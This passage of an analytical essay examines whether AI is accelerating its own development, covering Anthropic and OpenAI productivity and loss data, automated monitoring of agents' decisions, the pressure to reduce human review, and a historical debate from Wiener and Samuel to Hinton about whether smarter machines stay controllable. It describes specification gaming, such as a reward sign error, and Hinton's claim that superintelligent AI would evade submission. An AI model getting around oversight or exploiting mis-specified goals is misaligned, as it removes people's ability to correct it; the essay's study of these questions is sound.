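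Anthropic warned in June that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstated its engineers' gain in productivity, since counting lines ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, but Anthropic suspected that the real gain was somewhat smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

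Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued that a researcher who produces eight times as much code has more than doubled their total output, provided the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A comment on Kwa's note illustrates why that condition matters. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, nothing can speed up the other half, and every result needs both. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the number of results, which would require only twice as much code. If the researcher produces eight times as much, either most of the extra code adds little or the rest of the job has become faster too.

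Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because experiments also need computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double if research staff worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it was seeing. Because two well-informed groups disagree this much about how productivity gains translate into AI progress, productivity surveys can't establish how fast AI is improving.

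To measure progress itself, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimated pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies.

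Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The public part of the evidence also has a rival explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because coding agents were still too weak. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025, and this might be a delayed gain from the same kind of training. A single gain from a new training method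 would leave progress at its new rate, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it. A year of data from one company is too little to tell which explanation is right.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a different measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers test it on text it has never seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next, its loss over N pieces is:

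L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The losses below are Pachocki's. The other columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right answer |
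|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The gain from a rise of 37 to 47 per cent multiplies over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical passage of 100 pieces about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

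In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

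These data are evidence that pretraining has not levelled off, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is much less clear whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI says that its coding agent contributed to ideas about pretraining, and that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours, working alone, rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once, on computers that had become much more powerful in the meantime. That would produce the same kink in the graph, and the loss should then fall more slowly once the backlog runs out.

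A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean that models are becoming capable seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. Broader measures of ability show no matching break in trend for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A model that predicts text better might gain less from reasoning at length, so its overall ability would rise more slowly than its loss falls.

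Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics in 2026. The loss curve is compatible with that, but also with gw's backlog.

### How far the remaining human work limits speed

Suppose people still do a share h of the work at their old pace, and machines do the rest s times faster. Here h is the share of time that this part of the work took before machines helped. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of:

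1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the machines become, the factor can never exceed 1/h.

| Share people still do | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Most of the possible acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work. Automating the first 90 per cent speeds the work up at most tenfold, and automating the next 9 per cent can speed it up another tenfold. Even a company that automated its work at a steady rate might therefore see fairly modest gains for years and then very large ones within a short time.

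Anthropic's figure is that Claude led 26 per cent of the work, but people still give instructions and check results in that part, so it is not fully automated. In most of the remaining work Claude collaborates, so people no longer do it at their old pace. The collaboration could easily affect the overall speed more than the incomplete automation does, because it applies to about two and a half times as much work. Using 26 per cent as the automated share in the formula ignores both effects and implies that research could go at most 1.35 times faster. METR's central estimate was a doubling, with about four-fifths of the gain due to AI, which makes AI's contribution roughly 1.8 times.

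Checking is optional in a way that other work is not. Suppose a program once took ten hours to write, and a person now spends one hour checking a version that Claude writes almost instantly. The person's share is 10 per cent of the original time, which limits the speed-up to ten times. If the company checks only one program in ten, the average share falls to 1 per cent and the limit rises to a hundred times, even though Claude is no more capable than before.

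Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that later caused failures of Anthropic's chatbot site. This shows that the tool is a useful addition to human review, but doesn't establish that it is good enough to replace human reviewers.

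Anthropic has already had to stop checking all of its agents' actions by hand. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and checking each one for ten seconds would have occupied about 17,000 people full time. Instead, an automated monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and about 50 of those reach a person.

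People can slow machines down to a human pace by requiring human approval of every step, as the argument from permission claims, but only for as long as they keep requiring it. Each company can work faster by checking less, and the pressure to do so grows as the machines get faster, because each hour of human review then delays more work.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2040

Informed people looking at the same evidence forecast very different dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November. All the update's contributors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers choose to slow down substantially. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Before the update, even the contributor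 who expected AI able to replace the best researchers soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his view in the same direction three days later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

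The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so doubts about the cause of such speed-ups also apply to the forecast. Extrapolating from Claude's share of the work is no more reliable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If "less than 1 per cent" is treated as 1 per cent, a straight line through the two published figures reaches 90 per cent around the end of 2027, while an S-curve reaches it in February 2027. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder than the first.

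Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test in which the group gave six leading models real tasks from its own work in November. None of them, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard it expects of its employees. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, and METR's estimate for Anthropic also rests largely on such tasks.

Fully automating AI research would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates only if all three stages together are strong enough. Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first stage. He thinks they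 are weaker evidence for the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow research later even though it did not prevent a doubling. He therefore now expects automated AI research much sooner, but has raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion only moderately. Someone could reasonably agree with the AI Futures Project about when machines will replace AI researchers and still doubt that superintelligence will follow soon after.

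### Klainerman on improvement that sustains itself

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that AI is close to improving itself without people. In his October essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own software for writing code and tests the changes. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that its developers use to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman argues that people chose the goal and built the process in each case. He calls improving components under human direction "radically different" from a process that keeps itself going with only computers, power and data.

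He compares the problem to making a living cell. Chemists can produce many of a cell's components separately, but after seventy years of work they still can't get the components to sustain one another. Reactions that succeed alone can fail when another compound is present. In one experiment he cites, adding one substance sharply cut the yield of lipids, the fatty molecules that form cell membranes.

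The analogy with building a living cell fails at an important point. A half-finished cell does nothing, so chemists have to get everything right before they have a living system to improve. An AI company already works, with people in many of the roles, so it can hand those roles to machines one at a time and take a role back if the result is bad.

Klainerman could reply that the last roles are the ones the rest of the work depends on, and Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. In one experiment, the company had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week and closed 23 per cent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring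 rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. This resembles Klainerman's point about chemistry, since a method that worked in isolation did less well in the system it was meant for.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A Claude judge, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments at which people had gone wrong, so the results are better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is good.

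Klainerman's deeper claim is that machines optimise within a framework and don't invent new ones. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a good test of this claim, because he wrote partly in response to it. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. As many as 10,000 agents had worked on it. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on more than 370 open problems. In November mathematicians at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code.

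Klainerman says such results would not prove him wrong, because proving theorems is only part of mathematics. His example is the general equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve it. Évariste Galois later explained why with a theory of symmetry that transformed algebra, and mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof. On this view, AI systems have so far proved theorems but have not developed an explanatory theory like Galois's.

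This distinction is fair, but it now supports Klainerman's position less than it seems to. One of the October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. That is less than a new theory but more than a faster search through old methods. Galois's ideas became widely known only after his death, and it may likewise take years to find out whether any of the other papers contains the beginnings of a theory, since mathematicians are still working through them.

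The mathematical results are weaker evidence of self-improvement than enthusiasts suppose. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not become better at proving things by doing so. People also decided which famous problems to attack and paid for the computing. Mathematicians can check results with proof checkers, but AI researchers have nothing as good. A new training method may have to run for months on expensive computers before anybody knows whether it works at full scale.

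But the results do show how little work human direction can involve. Stating a problem that mathematicians wrote down decades ago takes almost no time compared with solving it. If AI research went the same way, people might still choose every goal while doing 1 per cent of the work, and the calculation above would allow progress up to a hundred times faster. Klainerman would be right that the process was not self-sustaining, since it would stop if people stopped supplying goals, but until then it could still move too fast for them to follow.

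## Wiener and Samuel in 1960: can an obedient machine outgrow its maker?

Klainerman's complaint that machines work only within a framework people have built for them is older than electronic computers. Ada Lovelace made a version of it in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was writing partly to temper her readers' expectations, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on the language used about AI, quotes her warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the Engine's powers. It also quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems".

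According to the argument from programming, remarks like these show that machines cannot outgrow their makers. The most interesting defender of its premise was Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, because he had written a program that beat him at draughts (checkers). In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener cited such programs in the journal *Science* as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Samuel replied four months later that no machine had done so.

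### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, had already answered several versions of Lovelace's remark. He answered the claim that machines never do anything really new by asking whether people can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He blamed this second claim on the false assumption that a mind that takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment.

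The rules of draughts determine whether the player who moves first can force a win, but a person can know the rules without knowing the answer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that following every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second. Nobody knew the answer until 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved, after eighteen years of computing, that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

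Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but above a critical size, the disturbance keeps growing. Most people are like the small pile, producing less than one new idea in reply to each idea they hear. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like the larger pile, but did not claim to know.

### Wiener on speed and understanding

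Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He objected especially to the public's conclusion that people can therefore step in and change what a machine is doing whenever they like.

Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand every part of any machine they build, but they may still act too late to control it. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even with perfect brakes. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Neither the car nor the factory has to be more intelligent than a person to cause this harm.

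Wiener drew a comparison with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot stand, because his body does not tell him what position it is in. People with a working off switch can be in a similar state if they don't know when to use it. His condition for effective control amounts to an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

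A faster machine reduces the right-hand side but doesn't change the left. This is also a problem for the argument from permission, because permission is worth little if people can withdraw it only after the event.

Wiener wrote that when people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His example was a machine that learns from war games how to fight a nuclear war. If the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war that the country did not survive.

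### Wiener's clever slave

Wiener thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want slaves to be intelligent enough to be useful and also submissive, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled what their less intelligent Roman masters did instead of obeying them, and he expected the same of machines as they improved.

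This is the weakest part of the article. Wiener names no such slave, and a captured Greek philosopher is a poor model for a machine because he had wishes of his own before anybody owned him. In Wiener's own fables, the harm comes from a request being carried out exactly as it was made. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is not clever and does not rebel. It carries water, as the boy who enchanted it told it to, until he nearly drowns. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

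The Greek slave example is better read as showing that a master who can't judge an adviser's reasoning may end up following the adviser's plans, even if the adviser never disobeys. Wiener's later remarks tend to support this reading. He told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was essentially "intellectual laziness". In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* that The Marginalian (2019) quotes, he wrote that the future would not be "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves wait on us.

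### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply made the newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM experts assure readers that electronic brains will not take over the world. The reply itself is more careful. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives its central passage, in which Samuel writes that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set. He also objects to Wiener calling conclusions the machine's own, because they are only the logical consequences of the program and the data.

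He then conceded that he could imagine programs that changed their own rules, and even a machine that designed and built a more capable one. But he held that no machine would do so "until it has been instructed as to how to proceed". That claim is compatible with everything Good predicted five years later, since an intelligence explosion could begin with an instruction.

### How the draughts program learned

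Samuel's program chose its moves and improved them as follows:

1. It looked several moves ahead, usually at least three, and listed the positions that could result.
2. It gave each position a score, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆. Each x measured a feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each w was the weight the program gave that feature. A separate term counted the advantage in pieces.
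3. It chose the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent would always make the most damaging reply.
4. After each move, it compared its earlier score for the game with a new one that it got by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in its favour deserved more weight. If it was lower, they deserved less.
5. It dropped features that kept proving unhelpful and replaced them from a reserve list.

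To speed up learning, Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. Samuel said the program needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to become better than him, though Wiener put it at 10 to 20. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who worked on AI at Edinburgh, rated the program a good county player, far above Samuel's own level. He thought its success had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in".

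Samuel wrote all 38 features from which the program picked its 16, and he admitted that he had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own. But there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, not counting the possible weights, and he had not told the program which choice was good. He could not have done so, because he had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use.

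Samuel also did not always know what the program was doing. In the first 28 games of self-play, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them came back with their signs reversed, so that the program now scored as bad what it had earlier scored as good. Samuel called the learning "quite erratic". He later worked out several of the causes. One was that bad play by an opponent easily fooled the program. During the next series, a programming error disabled Beta's copying of Alpha for part of the time, though the machine itself was working correctly and did exactly what its program specified.

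Both men could have cited this episode in support of their views. Samuel came to understand the faults, and he could restore an earlier version by hand. But he understood them only after the games were over, as Wiener had warned, and the delay did no harm because nothing depended on a game of draughts.

### Caused, foreseen and no abler

The saying that nothing comes out which has not been put in can mean at least three things:

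- The program and its data cause everything that the machine does.
- The programmer can foresee everything that the machine does.
- The machine can do nothing better than the programmer can.

Samuel gave good reasons for the claim about causes, and it is true of any ordinary computer if "data" includes whatever the machine encounters while running. But the argument from programming needs the claim about ability. People tend to infer the second claim from the first by assuming that anyone who causes something by following a plan must have foreseen it, and that a machine that only carries out what its maker foresaw can't outdo its maker.

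Samuel's defeat refutes the claim about foresight. A programmer who could work out all his program's moves during a game could play at least as well as it does, by choosing the moves it would choose in his place. Samuel lost to his program, so he could not have worked out all its moves. The claim about ability fails even for machines that are predictable in principle. The designer of a pocket calculator understands every step by which it multiplies two ten-digit numbers, but can't multiply them himself in a tenth of a second.

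A more sophisticated defender might appeal to information theory. Let K stand for the length of the shortest program that produces something, a standard measure of how much information it contains. Then for any computer that follows fixed rules:

K(output) ≤ K(program and data) + c

Here c is a small constant that doesn't depend on the program. In this sense Samuel's saying is a theorem, and no machine adds information to what people and the world have given it. But the theorem puts no useful limit on ability. A short program that searches every line of play would play perfect draughts, so a perfect player has a very small K, but that program would take those 10^21 centuries to choose its first move. Good players differ from bad ones mostly in having a way to work out the consequences in a reasonable time, and a machine can find such a way without receiving any new information.

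### From 38 features to none

DeepMind's developers gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, a search method and a neural network with random settings, but no human games and no list of features. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. After about four of those hours it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs in the world, and in a later 1,000-game match it won 155 games and lost 6. Nobody at DeepMind could have supplied that skill, because no human player had it. So AlphaZero was not just reshuffling its developers' ideas, as a defender could still say of Samuel's program, since every feature that program used was his.

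In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues recovered a little of it by extracting some of AlphaZero's chess concepts. They showed examples of these concepts to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on new positions of the same kind. This fits Wiener's view that we can understand our machines sooner or later, though in this case it took about six years.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it might be a special case. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in October, is a harder test. Specialists had worked on it for 24 years, since Subhash Khot posed it in 2002. A proof is the purest example of what Samuel described, because every line follows logically from axioms that mathematicians chose long ago. But human mathematicians' proofs also follow from axioms, and they still count as discoveries, so this doesn't show that the AI's proof contained nothing new.

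The system that found this proof had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including mathematics, so its makers put in far more than AlphaZero's did. This suggests a stronger version of the argument from programming, in which the ceiling is everything humanity has written down rather than one programmer's knowledge. Even that high ceiling would rule out a superintelligence. But it is hard to reconcile with the proof, because the mathematicians whose work went into the training had not proved the conjecture, and the proof contains the construction that Moshkovitz called completely new.

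Understanding a result can also take far longer than producing it. Reading the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis at ten seconds a line would take about 25 years of full-time work, though mathematicians can rely on the proof checker in the meantime.

### What survives of Samuel's point

Samuel was right that a machine's growing ability does not by itself give it a new goal. He fixed whether his draughts program counted an advantage in pieces as good or bad, and learning could not change that. He noted that if he reversed this setting, the program would play "give-away" draughts, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would keep improving at it. The program could become much better than Samuel at either game, and he would still decide which one it played.

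Sixty years later, researchers at OpenAI reversed such a sign by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, reports that they were training a language model to write text that people rated highly, but a mistake in the code trained it to produce text they rated poorly. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished. As Samuel would have insisted, the machine had followed its program and the fault was human. It also fit Wiener's description of a machine that finishes its task before anybody can correct it.

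Samuel's confidence about intentions depended on the kind of machine he built. In his 1959 paper, he mentioned another approach, training a randomly connected network with rewards and punishments, and predicted that it should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He set it aside as impractical with the equipment of the day. Today's AI systems are much closer to that approach. Their developers choose the training data and the rewards, but the finished network has no single number that represents its goal and whose sign someone could check. What the network tends to do still results from people's choices, but it may not match their intentions.

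Samuel remained critical of Wiener. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. But he did not think that programming kept machines' abilities low. He pointed out that Wiener had been untroubled in 1952 because Wiener expected computers to remain severely limited, and that better hardware was already removing those limits. Samuel now expected computers to take over many of the tasks Wiener had thought beyond them. So although Samuel insisted that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, he gives no support to the conclusion that machine intelligence will stay bounded.

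### Vinge's willing slave

In 1993 Vinge imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, an extreme version of the relation between Samuel and his program. If the idea is coherent, Wiener was wrong to say that complete subservience and complete intelligence exclude each other. Samuel's program already obeyed him while surpassing him in one small field, and nothing in Wiener's article explains why that combination should fail in larger ones. Subservience and intelligence would conflict only if the slave had aims that competed with its owner's, and Wiener assumed such aims when he chose a Greek philosopher as his example.

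The picture is at least as damaging to the master-slave objection, because the slave's obedience does not limit its intelligence. Vinge thought that people who owned such slaves would live in "a new universe we never really understood". That is a singularity by the definition at the start, and it would arrive even if every machine obeyed its orders.

It is unclear whether anyone could build such a slave. Vinge said only that it would satisfy every "safe" wish, and added in brackets, "whatever that means". A wish can seem safe and still lead to harm, as the father's wish for £200 did in the story of the monkey's paw.

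## LeCun and Hinton on whether smarter machines will submit

Whether anyone could build Vinge's willing slave depends on where a machine's aims come from. Some defenders of the argument from will hold that machines can't have aims of their own. Others expect machines to have aims but think people will choose those aims and can make obedience one of them. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, takes the second view. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, thinks machines much smarter than us will get around any attempt to keep them submissive.

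### Domingos's route planner

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the argument clearly in a 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. People give a machine a goal, such as finding the shortest route from a hotel to an airport. The machine has a lot of freedom in how it reaches the goal and improves with experience, but the goal stays the same. People then check that the result is what they wanted and that the machine obeyed constraints such as the rules of the road. Domingos concludes that an AI is no more likely to turn against us than our own hands are.

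Later in the same article, Domingos warns that machines tend to take instructions too literally, and he advises readers to think twice before telling a self-driving car to get them to the airport on time at all costs. A car that ran every red light on the way would do harm without any will of its own, like the enchanted broom in Wiener's fable, so Domingos's case for safety has to rest on people checking what machines decide. People can easily check a route before they set off, but they can't check each of the billion decisions that Anthropic's agents made in August.

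### Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical argument

Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the much stronger claim, in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), that a machine equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. When the first edition appeared in 2022, Smith told Digital Trends, in *Why AI will never rule the world*, that a machine without a will can't have an evil will either. On this view, machines, like guns, are dangerous only because of the people who use them.

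Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restated the argument in October. Its main steps are:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living person in a natural and social environment. Such a system keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states.
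3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no program can reproduce what human intelligence does, including conversation and adapting to new situations.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) apply the same reasoning to will and consciousness in *Why machines do not understand*. They are materialists, so the argument doesn't depend on an immaterial soul.

They support the third step with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic comes from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, so a player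 who wins and loses equally often gets poorer. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,150, while the typical player has 52 pence.

Developers train a machine learning system to do well on average over a set of examples. Good results carry over reliably to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations that no earlier sample covers, so even excellent test results don't guarantee that a system will do well in the future.

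But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make success impossible. A doctor who moves to another country has no guarantee that her training will fit her new patients, but she usually copes. People also have to learn from a limited past in an unpredictable world, so that past must contain some patterns worth learning. The gamble isn't ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, and they would have to show that machines can't find patterns where people do.

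A separate problem with the fourth step is that it would also have to rule out systems that don't copy the brain. Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a conjecture that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to copy a brain exactly, but AI developers got past Allen's complexity brake by building systems that don't.

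### What AI has done since 2022

Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has fared worst on conversation. In the 2022 interview, Landgrebe recalled telling customers who asked for chatbots that "they won't work", because nobody could model conversation properly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By 2025, GPT-4.5 was passing for human in five-minute chats. Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably reply that people's intentions have little time to shift in five minutes. But a prediction that machines will fail at conversation is hard to test without a stated conversation length.

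Their main answer to AI's recent progress is that benchmark scores are unreliable. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Leading models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code to prevent this, leading models scored about 23 per cent when the test came out, against more than 70 per cent for comparable models on the older one. (Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new test was also harder.)

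Their criticism of benchmarks is mostly sound, though some flawed tests rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse than they were. But leaked answers can't explain a proof of something nobody had proved before, such as the Unique Games Conjecture. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a "logic system", their term for something explicit equations can capture, so success there doesn't carry over to open-ended situations. The distinction is fair, but much of AI research consists of mathematics and programming, so machines confined to logic systems might still do a large part of the work in Good's intelligence explosion.

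Even if Landgrebe and Smith were right, their argument would do little to support the master-slave objection, because the limits of mathematics would bound machine intelligence whether or not people controlled the machines.

### The exchange of August 2025

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton criticised technology companies for trying to keep people "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems. "That's not going to work," he said, because the machines will be much smarter than us and will find ways around it. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton expected such machines to manage us as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. Hinton proposed building in "maternal instincts" instead, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more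 intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to do this technically.

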